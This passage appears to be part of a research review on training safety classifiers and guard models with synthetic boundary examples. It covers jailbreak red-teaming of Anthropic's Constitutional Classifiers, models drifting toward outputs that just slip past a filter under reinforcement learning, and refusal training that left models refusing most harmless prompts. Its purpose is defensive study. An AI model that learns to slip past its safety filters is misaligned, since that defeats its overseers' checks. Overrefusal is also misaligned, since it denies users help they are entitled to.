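If leaving out one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.2, the feature has a retention of 0.1, so its influence depended mostly on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Reweighting the examples and several other standard training corrections did not close the gap, which is a reason to fix the data itself.

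Another check is to hide the part of the text that should determine the label. Wallace and colleagues trained a classifier on the statements without the passages. It scored 75.4% on the ordinary statements and 69.7% on those written against the retrained model, while always guessing the more common label would have scored only 55% to 59%. The statements alone therefore helped predict the labels, though less so for the adversarial ones. For an output classifier, a developer could show it only the prompt, or only the safe opening of replies in which the harm comes later. If it still predicts the labels well, it must be relying on something other than the harm.

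A developer who uses two generators can also swap them for the test. If model A wrote the harmful training examples and model B the harmless ones, the test should contain harmful text from B and harmless text from A. A classifier that has learned to recognize which model wrote the text will get most of the test examples wrong.

### From one kind of harm to another

Choi and colleagues, who built a specialist guard model, ran one of the few tests in which developers removed a whole group of fields from training. Their test set has 2,275 items, with 964 on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law. They trained the guard with and without its specialist examples, and also without the human-written examples from general safety datasets. The table shows the F1 scores.

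| Training data | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies | Public benchmarks, replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.3 | 92.7 | 78.5 |
| Without specialist examples | 85.3 | 92.0 | 77.9 |
| Without human-written examples | 93.4 | 92.3 | 73.9 |

Specialist training made a difference for prompts but very little for replies. Perhaps a guard that has learned to recognize harmful replies in general can also recognize them in medicine or law. The scores of two general guards fit this explanation. Llama Guard 3 scored 84.2 on the specialist replies, and a version of Aegis-Guard scored 87.2.

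The replies may also contain a shortcut. One model, Mistral, wrote the replies that complied with the prompts, and another, Gemma, wrote the refusals. A guard that learned to recognize Gemma's refusals would label them correctly in any field. If the general training examples also contained such refusals, removing the specialist ones would make little difference. Choi and colleagues made the training and test sets in much the same way, so the test would not reveal this shortcut.

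The labels are also less certain than "expert-annotated" suggests. Three language models labeled the whole test set, and several of the researchers with banking experience reviewed the finance items. The reviewers agreed closely with the models (kappa was 0.98 for replies), but starting from the models' labels may have raised the agreement. No specialists checked the medical and legal items. The guard's F1 on replies was 96.7 in finance but 86.2 in medicine, and without a medical review it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from the labels.

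In a more striking example, most of the apparent transfer had another cause. In one version of their experiment on refusing political manipulation, López-Ávila and colleagues trained the language model only on refusals. Its refusal rate on harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On three general-harm benchmarks covering other subjects, unsafe replies fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

But the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training. It had apparently learned to refuse anything that sounded alarming. An output classifier could likewise seem to carry its training over to new harms when it is only flagging more text of every kind, so evidence that training on one harm helps with another needs to include a false positive rate on hard negatives.

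Held-out matched pairs reveal this kind of error, because a model that refuses everything gets only the harmful half of each pair right. The refusal rates on the 1,539 held-out pairs described earlier imply that the model got both halves right in between 59% and 67% of pairs without boundary data, and between 84% and 88% with it.

The test pairs covered different political subtopics from the training pairs, so they test transfer within politics but not to another kind of harm. They also came from an earlier set of prompts that did not control length, and the researchers had not fully checked the training and test sets for near-duplicates.

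### From close cases to blatant ones

A classifier that can detect a hint of violence may not detect an open description of it. It would if all harmful texts lay on a single line from mild to severe, because anything beyond the cut-off would be harmful. But a classifier that uses many features has to learn about each one. In logistic regression, training changes a word's weight only when the word appears in an example. If the word "stab" never appears in the subtle examples, training on them teaches the classifier nothing about it.

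Hard negatives can make a classifier more likely to miss harm that the examples did not cover. If "stab" appears in 200 harmless examples, such as first aid advice and descriptions of stage fights, and in no harmful ones, the classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of safety. Matched pairs prevent this for words that appear in both halves, but a developer who wants only subtle harm may leave the most violent words out of the harmful halves.

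The 2019 experiment by Dinan and colleagues is still the best direct comparison because it added equal-sized sets of ordinary messages and subtler adversarial ones to the training data. Adding the adversarial set improved F1 on ordinary offensive messages nearly four-fifths as much as adding the ordinary set did, at least when the classifier had already trained on a large set of ordinary comments.

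In the hate speech project, the classifier trained only on round 4 scored 72.3 on round 1, compared with 92.0 for the one trained on the public data and the first three rounds. This is only indirect evidence that leaving out the earlier training weakens detection of blatant harm, because round 1 was not all blatant. In the full project, which kept the older data, the share of threats that got past the classifier stayed at about 18% from round 2 to round 4, even as the annotators became more skilled. The share for implied hate was 40.1% in round 2 and 44.5% in round 4.

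None of these tests rules out a rare, severe failure, such as when Redwood's classifier missed the exploding eyes. An average over thousands of obvious cases would hardly change if the classifier missed five very serious ones. A developer therefore needs to search separately for the worst harm that gets through, as well as score the classifier on blatant examples.

### From the training mix to ordinary traffic

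Training on boundary examples changes which texts a classifier treats as normal. In the hate speech project, 65% of the round 1 entries were hateful, and that round had no paired edits. After training on them, the classifier caught 91% of the hateful statements in HateCheck but got only 67% of the harmless ones right, fewer than before. The final version, which followed two rounds with paired edits, got 93% of the harmless ones right. The edits probably helped, but the researchers also changed several other things.

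The source of the harmless examples may matter as much as their number. López-Ávila and colleagues first reduced excessive refusals by adding harmless prompts with answers from an outside dataset, then replaced those answers with ones the model had written and a guard had checked. In one comparison, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe replies rose modestly elsewhere. The two sets used almost the same prompts, so the difference probably came from the new answers or from checking them.

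XSTest is useful for finding this problem but can't provide a false positive rate for ordinary traffic, because its prompts are much more alarming than most and there are only 250 of them. Even if they were a random sample of traffic and a classifier flagged none, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12,000 false alarms in a million harmless outputs. A good rate on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee a good rate on another, as HaloGuard 1.0's fivefold difference shows.

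None of the experiments above measured false alarms on a random sample of live traffic. Choi and colleagues caution that their synthetic data may not capture how varied and unpredictable real queries are. An operator could run a new classifier on 100,000 real outputs without letting it block anything, then have people read only the outputs it flags. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, they would read about 500 false alarms, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.46% and 0.54%. Measuring what the classifier misses would take much more work, because if subtle harm were as rare as in the earlier invented traffic, people would have to read about 500,000 outputs to collect 100 examples.

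## Does this training make a classifier harder to fool on purpose?

A classifier can judge 99 close cases in 100 correctly and still be easy to fool on purpose. Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of texts, but an attacker chooses the texts, needs only one harmful answer that gets through, and changes approach after each failure. Training on boundary examples may therefore improve a classifier's accuracy much more than its resistance to attack.

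### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful answers come in 100 equally common kinds, and that a classifier always catches 95 of them and always misses the other 5. The developer adds boundary examples that teach it to catch 4 of the 5 missed kinds, which cuts its false negative rate from 5% to 1%. An attacker who tries the kinds in random order used to need about 17 tries to find one the classifier misses, and now needs about 50. The false negative rate has fallen by 80%, but the attacker needs only about three times as many tries. Once the attacker finds the remaining missed kind, every answer of that kind gets through. Redwood's training also slowed attackers without stopping them, doubling the time contractors needed to find a miss.

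Boundary examples could still help in two ways. Matched pairs can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that attackers could exploit across many topics. Hard negatives can help less directly by reducing false alarms, which lets the operator lower the threshold and catch more attacks without blocking more harmless text than before.

The objection is that training constrains a classifier only on text that resembles the examples. Its scores on other text could be anything, and attackers have good reason to look for mistakes there. Redwood's classifier missed the exploding eyes even after training on thousands of subtler injuries. Some failures don't involve a boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which concerns prompts, reports that two of ten guard models sometimes wrote harmful text, such as disinformation articles,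 instead of giving a verdict.

### How Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run some of the largest public tests of synthetic training data against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters meant to stop the company's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field.

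One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the model's output without the prompt. Both are language models fine-tuned on data that the developers generate from a constitution:

1. The developers list harmful and harmless categories. In a version for chemical weapons, the harmful ones include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.
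2. A model with no training to refuse writes prompts that cover the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless outputs for each prompt.
3. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
4. Automated rewriting adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and outputs.

Because each prompt has both harmful and harmless outputs, a classifier can't infer the label from the prompt's topic. But Sharma and colleagues don't describe matching the two kinds of output in length or wording, so the outputs may differ in more than harmfulness.

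The harmless categories for chemical weapons fall into three groups: harmless chemistry, harm that has nothing to do with chemistry (such as making a fake ID), and harmless subjects outside chemistry. The second group counts as harmless here because this classifier's policy covers only chemical weapons, and Claude's other safeguards have to deal with other harms. The last group is mostly everyday subjects such as gardening, but some entries reuse words from the harmful list in another sense. For example, the harmful list includes concentrating chemical agents, and the harmless list includes "increasing concentration when working". Entries like this are hard negatives for a classifier that relies on individual words, although no careful reader would place them near the policy boundary.

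After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the full output will turn out to be harmful. If y is the label of the full output and p_t is the score after token t, training minimizes

λ × (next-token loss) + Σ_t −[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)].

The next-token loss keeps the model from changing too much by measuring how well it still predicts ordinary text. During use, a single high score stops the output, so training gradually replaces p_t with the highest score up to that point. On a test set of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 outputs revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

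### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a form of testing known as red teaming. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten harmful questions with a single jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model.

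None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too cautious to use. Redwood's filter, too, was reliable mostly because its threshold was very low. Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts. Claude with only its normal safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. An improved system did even better while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. However, the comparison favors the improved system because the red teamers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

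The version for chemical weapons had smaller drawbacks. It cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing the computing needed by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. False alarms were more common on chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of those asked by users and flagged 26% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

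In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration system on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. For the first five days, nobody got past all eight questions. Four people did in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

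The demonstration was easier to attack than a real service in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Attackers can learn from verdicts on their attempts, so the amount of feedback they get affects how long a defense lasts.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because one that answers only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success matters less when a harmful project has many steps. In their simplified model, someone completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on the best red teamer's results, they assume detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest, which gives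 a success rate of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step.

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. These figures hold only if the steps are independent and nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are unrealistic. The argument also doesn't apply to most subtle harms, because one bad answer about medicine or savings can do all the damage. Willison's objection therefore still applies to those harms.

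### What did the training data contribute?

To test whether the harmless categories helped, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the synthetic examples generated from those categories, but kept the ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%. This is likely because a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes it miss more attacks.

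This is good evidence for generating harmless examples from a policy, but not for placing them close to the boundary. The researchers also removed the three groups of harmless categories one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, but no group mattered most for both classifiers. If closeness were the main benefit, removing harmless chemistry should have hurt most. The test is crude, though, because harmless chemistry includes subjects far from weapons, such as baking.

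Two preliminary findings come closer to testing boundary examples, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Adding harmless categories that an earlier classifier had wrongly refused reduced false positives. But the developers left automated red-teaming data out of the chemical weapons version. That data combines new attacks written by a language model with generated conversations containing harmless questions about the same dangerous topics. The developers found that these harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

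Label quality could explain the difference. A category that the classifier wrongly refuses may be clear under the policy, so its examples have reliable labels, whereas harmless questions about a weapon can lie near the policy boundary, where labels are least reliable. This is only a guess, because Sharma and colleagues give no figures for either finding, and they did find automated red-teaming data useful in the prototype.

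Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting also generally improved resistance. Starting from a model that already had safety training made the classifiers worse, probably because that training conflicted with the classifiers' narrower policy.

### Judging the whole exchange

Later tests revealed weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and outputs, because some outputs look harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the output as the model writes it. They reused the existing prompt classifier without special training for the new task. Any improvement therefore came from what the classifier could read, and perhaps from its size, since the old output classifier was smaller.

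This takes more compute because a fairly large model has to read everything. In the next version, a small classifier screened all the traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier never blocked anything by itself. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads Claude's own hidden states.

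The table compares the four systems, with compute shown relative to that of the separate classifiers. A high-risk jailbreak gets answers to more than five of eight harmful questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
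| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Such small counts make it hard to rank the systems. At the separate classifiers' rate, attackers would be expected to find about four jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, but they would find two or fewer about one time in five by chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the separate classifiers' rate, which is stronger evidence that judging whole exchanges helps. The rewards, the questions and the model under attack also varied between tests, so the classifiers may not account for all of the difference.

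### Two classifiers with different errors

The probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's hidden states and turns it into a probability. This costs almost nothing, since Claude computes those states anyway. Two changes to its training mattered. The probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray spike doesn't stop an output. The training loss also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. If z_t is the averaged score after token t, before conversion to a probability, the weight is

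w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s).

Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the conflicting labels would push the opening's score toward 0.5. With the weighted loss, the probe can score the opening as harmless and react when the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues addressed much the same problem with specially constructed examples, while here a different loss function partly served that purpose.

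The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives a harmful exchange a score of 3 (a probability of 0.95) and the classifier gives it −1 (a probability of 0.27). The combined score is 1.2, or a probability of 0.77, so at a threshold of 0.5 the combined system flags an exchange that the classifier alone would miss. Combining them helps in this way only if the probe and the classifier miss different exchanges.

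Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been in the training data. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it took less compute. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference must come mainly from their inputs and how they work.

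Combining classifiers that make different errors can protect against gaps that no one has found yet, which training on known misses can't be relied on to do. But the 7,000 attacks were a fixed set, and their writers had not been trying to fool this pair of classifiers. A harmful exchange also never reaches the exchange classifier if the probe scores it low enough.

Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the probe's yes-or-no training labels with graded scores from a larger classifier, but the probe performed about the same. Those scores reflected a model's confidence, so the result is weak evidence about labels that record disagreement between people.

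These experiments compare architectures, loss functions and the hidden layers a probe reads, but none isolates the effect of boundary examples. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, using targeted synthetic data to teach the intended boundary, mainly to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2026 summary, also mentions such examples only as a possible improvement.

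At that point, the final system had withstood about 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty program had already found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort. The final system's January record ended in May 2026, when *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported high rates of evasion against the classifiers on three deployed Claude models.

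Everyday monitoring also shows signs of gaps. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Finding gaps is also becoming easier to automate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. Such a method could supply far more examples that classifiers miss, for use in training, than human contractors can, but attackers may build similar tools.

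### Pressure from the model being filtered

A language model can learn to get past a classifier even when nobody is trying to fool it. Developers often train a model to produce fewer outputs that its classifier blocks. Ball and Haupt argue that this pushes the model toward outputs just on the safe side of the classifier's boundary, where the classifier makes the most mistakes. The training favors outputs that the classifier lets through, much as Redwood's contractors kept the edits that lowered a classifier's score.

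Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, combines the reward for staying away from the boundary with one for usefulness:

R = u + λ|t − τ|,

where u is a separate model's rating of the output's usefulness, t is the filter's score, τ is the threshold and λ sets the weight of the boundary term. In the main experiment, λ was 1 and τ was 0.5. The table shows how this can change which reply training favors. The numbers are invented, and the ordinary reward is the reply's usefulness if it passes the filter and zero if it doesn't.

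| Reply | Usefulness | Filter's score | Ordinary reward | Boundary Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Detailed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Very detailed | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 |

The ordinary reward favors the detailed reply, which scores just below the threshold, while Boundary Guidance favors the brief one. Boundary Guidance gives the same bonus to a reply that scores 0.98 as to one that scores 0.02, because the filter will almost certainly block the reply that scores 0.98. The model may therefore learn to write openly harmful text in some cases, which is acceptable only if the filter is always on.

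Ball and Haupt tested the method on four small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The training set had 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 rated the replies to a separate set of prompts from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harm. A blocked reply automatically got the lowest score on both scales, so the ratings measure the model and filter together.

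After training, between 97% and 100% of the replies to jailbreak prompts scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from between 80% and 93%. Each cell below gives average helpfulness, then average harm.

| Model | Before training | Usefulness reward only | Usefulness and boundary | Boundary reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.38 / 0.15 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.76 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
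| Gemma 2, 9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.65 / 0.11 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.79 / 0.05 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance made all four models less harmful than their untrained versions, with little or no loss of helpfulness. But for the three Qwen models, training on usefulness alone reduced harm about as much. The boundary term clearly helped only Gemma, whose replies became more harmful when it was trained on usefulness alone. Training on the boundary term alone worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything.

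The results also depend on which model does the rating and which one serves as the filter. Gemini 2.5 Flash still rated all four models trained on the boundary term alone as less harmful than before, but it rated three of them as less helpful. With the smaller ShieldGemma as the filter, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant rewarded high filter scores on replies to harmful prompts and low scores on replies to safe prompts, regardless of what the replies said. Harm rose for three of the four models and nearly doubled for the largest, from 0.14 to 0.27. The models wrote more openly harmful replies, and the filter did not catch all of them.

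Ball and Haupt show that rewarding distance from the boundary moves scores away from it. Their experiments don't establish that scores drift toward the boundary, because they never trained a model just to avoid the filter and then checked whether its scores gathered near 0.5.

Because Boundary Guidance would leave fewer outputs near the filter's boundary, confident misses would make up a larger share of the harmful outputs that get through. Ball and Haupt warn that the model might also produce more of them. Retraining the filter would move its boundary, which could undo some of the benefit because the model would have learned to avoid the old one. Ball and Haupt leave the effect of changing filters to future work.

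## Are boundary examples still needed when a large model can read the policy?

A developer could skip the training examples and ask a large language model to judge each output against the written policy. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which tests filters for prompts, reports that asking general models whether a question was harmful worked far better than the specialized filters on the market. Some of those filters caught almost nothing when a user asked a harmful question directly or in an unfamiliar encoding.

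If large models can already judge close cases, synthetic boundary examples may be little more than a way to get the same judgments from a cheaper model. When a filter has to check every output, cost, delay and how easily the operator can change the policy all matter.

### A cheaper copy of the larger model

In the BARRED experiments, GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 close cases for each of four tasks and debated their labels. Mazza and Levi fine-tuned the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on these cases and compared it with models that received only the task's policy, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. The table shows accuracy on human-labeled tests.

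| Model | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Plan checking | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Training greatly improved the small model on the first and third tasks, where it had been close to guessing. But it beat GPT-5-mini, the model that made its training data, by only about three test items out of 158 on repeated messages and two out of 164 on plan checking, and it had no lead on privacy. On these three tasks, the examples mostly transferred the larger model's judgment to the small one.

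A small model trained on the examples is still worth having because it costs less to run than GPT-5-mini. Each example takes at least four calls to GPT-5-mini: one to write it, one for the advocate and two for the judges. If revisions and second rounds bring the average to ten, the whole set of 1,000 examples takes 10,000 calls. A service that produces a million outputs a day would make as many calls by having GPT-5-mini check 1% of one day's outputs. Once the small model is trained, the operator pays only to run it.

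The experiments don't show that the examples had to be close to the boundary, because Mazza and Levi didn't train a model on easy examples for comparison. They did find that accuracy rose as they generated examples from more kinds of situations, quickly at first and then more slowly.

### Why did the copy do better on health advice?

On the fourth task, the trained model beat GPT-5-mini by 16 points, or 32 of 200 items, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This is partly because GPT-5-mini did badly. Even the untrained GPT-4.1-nano beat it by 7 points, and training added only 9 more, compared with 44 on repeated messages.

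GPT-5-mini may define "health advice" differently from the people who labeled the benchmark. It scored 0.94 on synthetic health examples, which were generated in a similar way to the training data, but only 0.73 on the human-labeled ones. Mazza and Levi had people verify the synthetic labels, so those labels weren't simply GPT-5-mini's opinion. The higher score on the synthetic examples may just mean that they were clearer.

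This doesn't explain why a model trained on GPT-5-mini's examples agreed with the benchmark more than GPT-5-mini did. The small model's starting point isn't enough to explain it, because Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, rose from 0.60 to 0.85 after the same training. A likelier reason is that writing a text to fit a label is easier than labeling someone else's text. A model asked for a reply without health advice can write one that plainly has none, and the judges send back many of the doubtful examples. GPT-5-mini could therefore produce mostly correct examples while misjudging many of the benchmark's texts.

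The benchmark also supplied 20 unlabeled texts as starting points, which may have made the synthetic examples resemble the test. But the plan-checking examples also used starting points from their own benchmark, and training gave no comparable lead there. To separate these explanations, one could add a fuller definition of health advice, or some of the synthetic examples, to GPT-5-mini's prompt. If its accuracy rose to 0.89, that would suggest it had lacked a clear policy rather than training.

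### Changing the policy

A model that reads the policy is easier to update when the policy changes, because the operator only has to edit the text. A trained classifier needs new examples and another round of training. BARRED reduces this work, since a new policy needs only another 1,000 generated examples, but someone still has to check that the new classifier works.

OpenAI built an internal model called Safety Reasoner for this purpose. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the model lets the company update its policies faster than it could by retraining a classifier. OpenAI often launches new products with strict policies, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the products. The two open gpt-oss-safeguard models are based on the same approach.

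Reading a policy well also takes training. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model judged texts under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for all of them. This rule produces low scores even for accurate models. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only about 48% of the time if its errors were independent. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% right, against 32.5% for the general model it was based on and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained on policy-labeling tasks, got 52.2%. Its training therefore also used labeled examples, but they taught it to apply policies in general rather than one in particular.

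OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard and may be the better choice for complex risks. This supports training on examples, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the samples were synthetic or close to a boundary.

### Fewer examples, and harder ones

Training a guard to write out its reasoning may reduce the number of examples it needs. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested this at NVIDIA with Llama 3.1 8B. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, explain the labels in WildGuardMix, then trained the guard to write similar explanations before its verdict. They also tested the guard on custom policies, some of which contradicted what it had learned. One set, for instance, allowed slurs in games and graphic descriptions in legal work. The table shows F1 scores.

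| Training | Replies | Prompts and replies | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, full dataset | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning, full dataset | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples used 50 times | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Reasoning, with extra training on difficult examples | 0.846 | 0.848 | 0.875 |

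A guard trained with reasoning performed about as well with 5,000 random examples as with the full dataset. These results don't show how well a labels-only guard would perform with the same 5,000, so redundancy in the dataset may explain part of this result. Still, if a few thousand examples are enough for the ordinary cases, a developer can search the remaining examples for difficult cases.

Sreedhar and colleagues did this by running the trained guard four times on each example, much as GuardReasoner's developers did. The guard was right all four times on 85% of the examples. They counted an example as difficult if the guard got it right two or three times, added extra copies of the difficult examples to the training data and trained the guard again. F1 on replies rose by a point, and the overall average rose by slightly less. They didn't test a second round with extra copies of random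 examples, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples lowered the overall score.

That is a small gain from concentrating on the boundary, but the search left out every example that the guard got wrong three or four times, including any confident misses. The tests were also general benchmarks, so they might not show an improvement on subtle harm.

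Reasoning helped most on the custom policies, where it raised F1 by about 3 points. Adding training conversations labeled by whether they kept to the topics an operator allowed further raised the score of the guard trained on 5,000 examples, from 0.871 to 0.893. Even a guard that reads the policy can therefore benefit from examples of unfamiliar rules.

### Does a guard need to reason?

For a fixed policy, reasoning may not improve a guard model's performance. Na trained a guard based on Llama 3.2 1B with and without written reasoning, on the same 127,465 conversations. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a labels-only model with less than a third as many parameters, scored 82.90 using about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's compute.

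The guard's reasoning seems to have had little effect on its verdict, which was apparently fixed before the explanation was written. When Na regenerated the reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe on the guard's hidden states gave the harmful class a probability of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict.

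Reasoning can make a guard worse at a strict threshold. As described earlier, LeanGuard had much higher recall than the reasoning guard at a 1% false positive rate. This was because the reasoning guard gave nearly all texts extreme scores, which made them hard to rank. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found the same problem in detecting both unsafe text and hallucinations. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce recall when few false alarms were acceptable.

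Na suggests that the F1 scores may have tied either because moderation doesn't need reasoning or because the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. The second explanation would matter a great deal for subtle harm. A linear classifier on LeanGuard's internal representation separated harmful from harmless texts with an AUROC of 0.926, so few of the cases can have needed multi-step reasoning. Na expects reasoning to help with policies whose rules interact, which fits NVIDIA's gains on custom policies. Deciding whether advice about savings is reckless, given the user's age, debts and plans, may be a task of this kind, but neither study tested such a task.

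LeanGuard was also robust to random label errors, with its F1 falling only from 83.0 to 80.6 when 30% of its training labels were deliberately reversed. Labeling errors near the policy boundary are often consistent rather than random, so they may reduce performance more.

### Delay, and who chooses what the large model reads

In the NVIDIA tests, full reasoning increased the average processing time per text by 170.7%, from 0.019 seconds to about 0.05. One-sentence reasoning increased it by only 34.9% and did just as well as full reasoning on standard benchmarks, but it lost most of full reasoning's advantage on custom policies. The researchers processed texts in batches on eight powerful chips, so a single user would probably wait longer than these averages suggest.

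A developer can also train one guard to work with or without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues included reasoning in half of the examples and added a marker showing which mode to use. Without reasoning, this guard scored 0.847 on standard benchmarks, better than the labels-only guard and just as fast. On custom policies it scored 0.855 without reasoning and 0.868 with it. An operator could leave reasoning off until the policy changes. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in its hidden states instead of in text. It can still miss harmful inputs and flag harmless ones when they are ambiguous or depend on context.

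Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has used up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in recent launches. Even so, OpenAI doesn't run Safety Reasoner on everything. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner assesses, and in some cases it runs Safety Reasoner in the background when the user already has the answer.

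The small trained classifier still matters in this arrangement because the large model judges only the outputs it passes on. Suppose the small classifier passes on 90% of blatant harm and 40% of subtle harm. Even if the large model judges everything it receives perfectly, the system misses 60% of the subtle harm. Boundary examples and confident misses would therefore be most useful for training the small classifier.

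### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

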